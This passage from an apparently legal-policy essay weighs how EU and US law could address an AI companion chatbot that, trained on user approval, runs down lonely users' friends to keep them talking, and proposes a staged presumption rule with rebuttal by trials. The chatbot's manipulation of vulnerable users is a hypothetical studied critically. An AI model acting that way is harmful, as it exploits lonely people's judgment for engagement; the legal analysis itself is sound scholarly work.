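In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) try to keep more of the concept of intent by proposing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Their approach could help where a law already requires intent. But for the companion app, it would bring back the difficult question of whether the chatbot has learned a goal or just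 a habit, even though its lonely users have the same problem in both cases.

### Effect only: consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading or unduly pressuring consumers in ways likely to change their decisions. It applies even if the practice does no significant harm, according to Pappalardo's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* (2025).

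The US Federal Trade Commission Act similarly bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and the Commission doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead them.

The premise of judging by effect is that a customer loses just as much if the company meant no harm. A rule about effects alone would also prohibit honest persuasion, but consumer law avoids this by considering the means used, as competition law does. Under this approach, the companion app may remind people that it is available at three in the morning but may not invent a story about their friends.

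Cancelling an evening with friends is less clearly the kind of decision consumer law protects. The directive covers "transactional" decisions, such as buying or keeping a product. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that the act would confirm existing interpretations that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision and that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because of age or disability.

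A regulator could therefore argue that the protected decision is to stay in and keep chatting. This would bring the case within consumer law, although it is odd for the law to see the evening with friends only as time away from the app. The company could still dispute that loneliness makes someone vulnerable in the legal sense. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

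The effect rule also depends on someone being able to show the effect. Consumer law makes this easier when a practice particularly affects an identifiable vulnerable group and the business could have foreseen this. The directive's test is then the effect on the average member of that group, so the relevant change is 6 percentage points rather than 0.12.

But the company has the data, and under a pure effect rule it has no reason to examine lonely users separately. Much like an intent test, the rule therefore rewards the company for not looking, though here the company avoids creating evidence of harm rather than evidence of knowledge. The proposed regulation has a similar weakness in its provisions on personalised advertising and prices, because businesses wouldn't have to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. The companion company might argue that it shouldn't have to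 either, though not very convincingly, since its own chatbot had learned to treat lonely users differently.

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. They may be right about the companion app, but existing law won't help the app's users much if no one has to check on them.

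### Either aim or effect

A rule that accepts either an aim or an effect seems to solve the problem, because it covers attempts to manipulate that fail as well as unintended manipulation that succeeds. The AI Act's ban on manipulation takes this approach. So does Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the Digital Services Act's recitals, this includes distortion "on purpose or in effect".

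Whichever test is accepted, the case can still fail on another condition. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, expects that authorities will find it very hard to prove that manipulation caused harm. The companion app distorts lonely users' decisions, but a court might not accept that its remarks are "purposefully manipulative", and one cancelled evening isn't significant harm.

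A year of cancelled evenings might count as significant harm, and Krook notes that harm under the AI Act can build up over time. But no single conversation looks serious, and people who were already unwell might have got worse even without the chatbot. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. His widow blamed the chatbot, but Krook thinks it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

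The Digital Services Act doesn't require significant harm, but it probably doesn't apply to the companion app. Its rule covers only online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, and the app's conversations are private. The rule also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

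The rule also leaves a gap because it covers only the interface. Leiser compares this to regulating the colour of a house's walls but not its foundations. The companion app might have fair buttons and menus, while its training has produced the remarks about friends.

Supporters of the AI Act could answer that a rule with two routes to liability needs strict conditions, because otherwise authorities would have two chances to condemn a harmless product. That is reasonable, but the same conditions make it hard to help the 1,200 people.

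### In stages: the competition law model

Competition law offers another way to limit mistakes. Applied to AI manipulation, it could work like this:

1. Lawmakers list techniques that they consider harmful, such as running down a user's friends to keep the user talking. If an authority shows that a system repeatedly uses one, the law presumes harm.
2. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about its own system. If the evidence is good enough to raise real doubt, the authority has to prove the harm.
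3. For techniques that aren't on the list, the authority has to prove the effect from the start, by comparing the system with a suitable alternative.
4. The developer can justify the technique if it proves a benefit that a less manipulative design couldn't achieve. Fake scam messages in security training are an example.
5. If there is no such defence, the authority can order the developer to stop. It can also impose a fine, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

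This sequence extends competition law to AI, but others have proposed parts of it for consumer law. The closest proposal is *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. It would treat addictive design as "presumptively unfair" if the design removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling.

DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, recommends a longer blacklist and a broad general rule. It would also make businesses prove that their designs don't exploit vulnerable users. The reason, according to a related DSA Observatory policy brief (2026), is that unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture. The brief quotes Micklitz and colleagues, who would require a business to explain itself and disclose evidence once there is some indication of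 unfairness. Without that condition, every developer would have to prove that its chatbot is harmless before anyone had seen a problem.

The Commission's proposal adopts the list without allowing rebuttal. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers and ban some listed designs in all circumstances. It would apply to any business with an online interface, although it is unclear whether a chatbot's replies count as part of one. The Commission could extend the list without a new law, which partly answers the objection that lists go out of date. It is harder to say whether the EU treaties allow the Commission to add outright bans this way.

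In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much for users to do. That would be a serious weakness in the companion app case, because the users most affected are the ones who liked the app's replies.

### The companion app under the staged rule

Suppose testers pose as lonely people and mention an evening out in 1,000 conversations. The chatbot speaks badly of their friends in 240 of them. When it is instructed only to help people decide, it does so in 10. If this technique is on the list, the authority can presume harm from these results without finding any of the 1,200.

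The company answers with its trial of 2,000 users in each group, which found no significant difference. A trial of that size would find no significant difference about 95 times in 100, whether the chatbot was causing all 1,200 cancellations or was harmless. By Salop's reasoning about rebuttals, a result that is equally likely either way should carry no weight.

A trial on 500 lonely users in each group would be much more informative. It would find no effect about 95% of the time if the chatbot had none, but only about 20% of the time if the effect was as large as it is here. If two out of three chatbots that use this technique do such harm, finding no effect would reduce the probability of harm from 67% to about 30%. The company should then win, unless the authority has better evidence.

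The staged rule's main advantage is that it gives the company a reason to run this trial. Under an intent test or a pure effect rule, studying lonely users separately mostly creates evidence against the company. Under the staged rule, it can also clear the company. The company could ask volunteers to complete a loneliness questionnaire, then give a corrected version to half of those who score highly, without exposing anyone to a new risk.

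Small developers might object that they can't do this, because an app with 3,000 users would have only about 60 very lonely ones. But a small developer could contest whether its chatbot uses the technique, or remove it. Removing it would usually be cheaper than running a trial, and would be an acceptable outcome for most techniques on a well-written list.

### Does the technique predict the harm?

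A more fundamental objection is that the list assumes certain techniques lead to harm. The chatbot experiments support this assumption much less strongly than the evidence courts have supports the same assumption about price-fixing. On public policy, for instance, Akbulut and colleagues found that using many more manipulative cues made little difference.

Leiser has compiled a table that matches psychological techniques with possible harms, and a lawmaker might start from a table like this. It lists subliminal messages, for example, next to impulsive behaviour and unhealthy consumption. But it doesn't show how often the techniques lead to those harms, and a lawmaker would need some idea of that to justify a presumption.

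The best reply is that some techniques cause process harm even when they fail. A chatbot that falsely tells a lonely user that their friends were laughing at them wrongs the user, even if the user goes out anyway. Lawmakers can object to these techniques without predicting how many people will stay at home, just as they can prohibit lying to customers without counting the lost sales.

This is a good reply, but it changes the rule. If a technique is on the list because of process harm, a trial showing that nobody cancelled any plans can't rebut the case, because the authority never claimed that anyone did. De Ridder makes much the same point about conduct like removing a rival's railway track.

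It therefore seems better to have two lists:

- **Techniques with no honest use.** Examples are inventing a cancellation fee or claiming that the user's friends mocked them. Lawmakers could ban these because of process harm, and evidence about effects would matter only for the size of a fine or for compensation.
- **Techniques that look like legitimate advice.** Examples are criticising a user's friends or mentioning their loneliness. Here the law would presume that repeated use harms people's decisions, and the developer could show that it doesn't.

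The companion app belongs on the second list, because sometimes a user should cancel. If someone says that a friend keeps borrowing money and threatening them, a good chatbot would question the friendship, and a ban on criticising friends would get in the way of that. A narrower entry could cover criticism that has no basis in what the user has said, or that the chatbot uses to keep the user in the conversation. Testers could check for both by changing what the simulated user says about the friend.

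Regulators have good reasons to order a company to stop causing process harm, even if a critic might call such harm too common to regulate. People make each other feel guilty all the time without being fined, but a company can repeat the same trick with thousands of lonely people, it profits from their attention, and it can usually remove the trick without losing anything its customers want. These reasons would hardly justify the largest fines in the AI Act if no one had suffered any further harm.

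The second list still needs evidence, which would be weak at first. Authorities could start with a short list and extend it through effects cases, as Monti suggests for competition law. They should also remove techniques that turn out to have little effect.

Another rule would list rewards instead of techniques. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, warns that advertising could give chatbots the same incentives that damaged social media, and wants the law to target such structural causes. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and many rely on it for emotional support. A presumption against training on approval would cover the companion app, but also many ordinary chatbots. It seems more sensible to treat the reward as a reason to test for harm than as proof of it.

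### Claims by individual users

EU product liability law already shifts proof in stages. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them in several ways:

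- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

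The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. The directive also limits compensation to injury, property damage and lost data, so it doesn't cover a lost friendship or a wasted subscription fee. A companion app user could claim for psychological harm only if it was medically recognised.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for fault-based claims. If a company had breached a duty of care and the breach had probably influenced its AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The presumption would have helped a user connect careless training to the chatbot's remarks, but not the remarks to the cancelled evening, which is the harder step in this case.

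Neither directive solves a basic problem with individual claims. In one month, 3,200 lonely users cancel plans, and 2,000 of them would have done so without the chatbot. If one of the 3,200 becomes depressed and sues, the chance that the chatbot caused the cancellation is 1,200 in 3,200, or 37.5%, unless the transcript provides further evidence. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not could reject every claim, even though the chatbot caused 1,200 of the cancellations. A regulator can avoid this problem by proving harm to the group, much as the Commission proved harm to the market in *Google Android*.

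### Fault and the fine

Under the staged rule, the authority considers the company's knowledge only when deciding on a fine. The companion company would have trouble defending itself because it looks negligent. It trained its chatbot on approval, although OpenAI had publicly explained in 2025 how such training can go wrong, and it never tested the chatbot on lonely users.

If the company had run the trial, seen the cancellations and kept the new version because people were using the app more, it would deserve a larger fine. But fining companies more when they know about a problem again gives them a reason not to look for one. Texas's defence for self-testing would help here if it also required the company to fix what it finds. A company that tested and corrected the chatbot would then pay nothing, while the fine for never testing would be high enough to make testing cheaper.

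The staged rule would help much less if the chatbot never criticised anyone's friends. Suppose it keeps the same 1,200 people at home just by being pleasant company. It would be using none of the listed techniques, so the authority would need the trial on lonely users. Even if the trial clearly showed the rise from 10% to 16%, a court would still have to decide whether the app had manipulated those people or they had just preferred to spend the evening with it.
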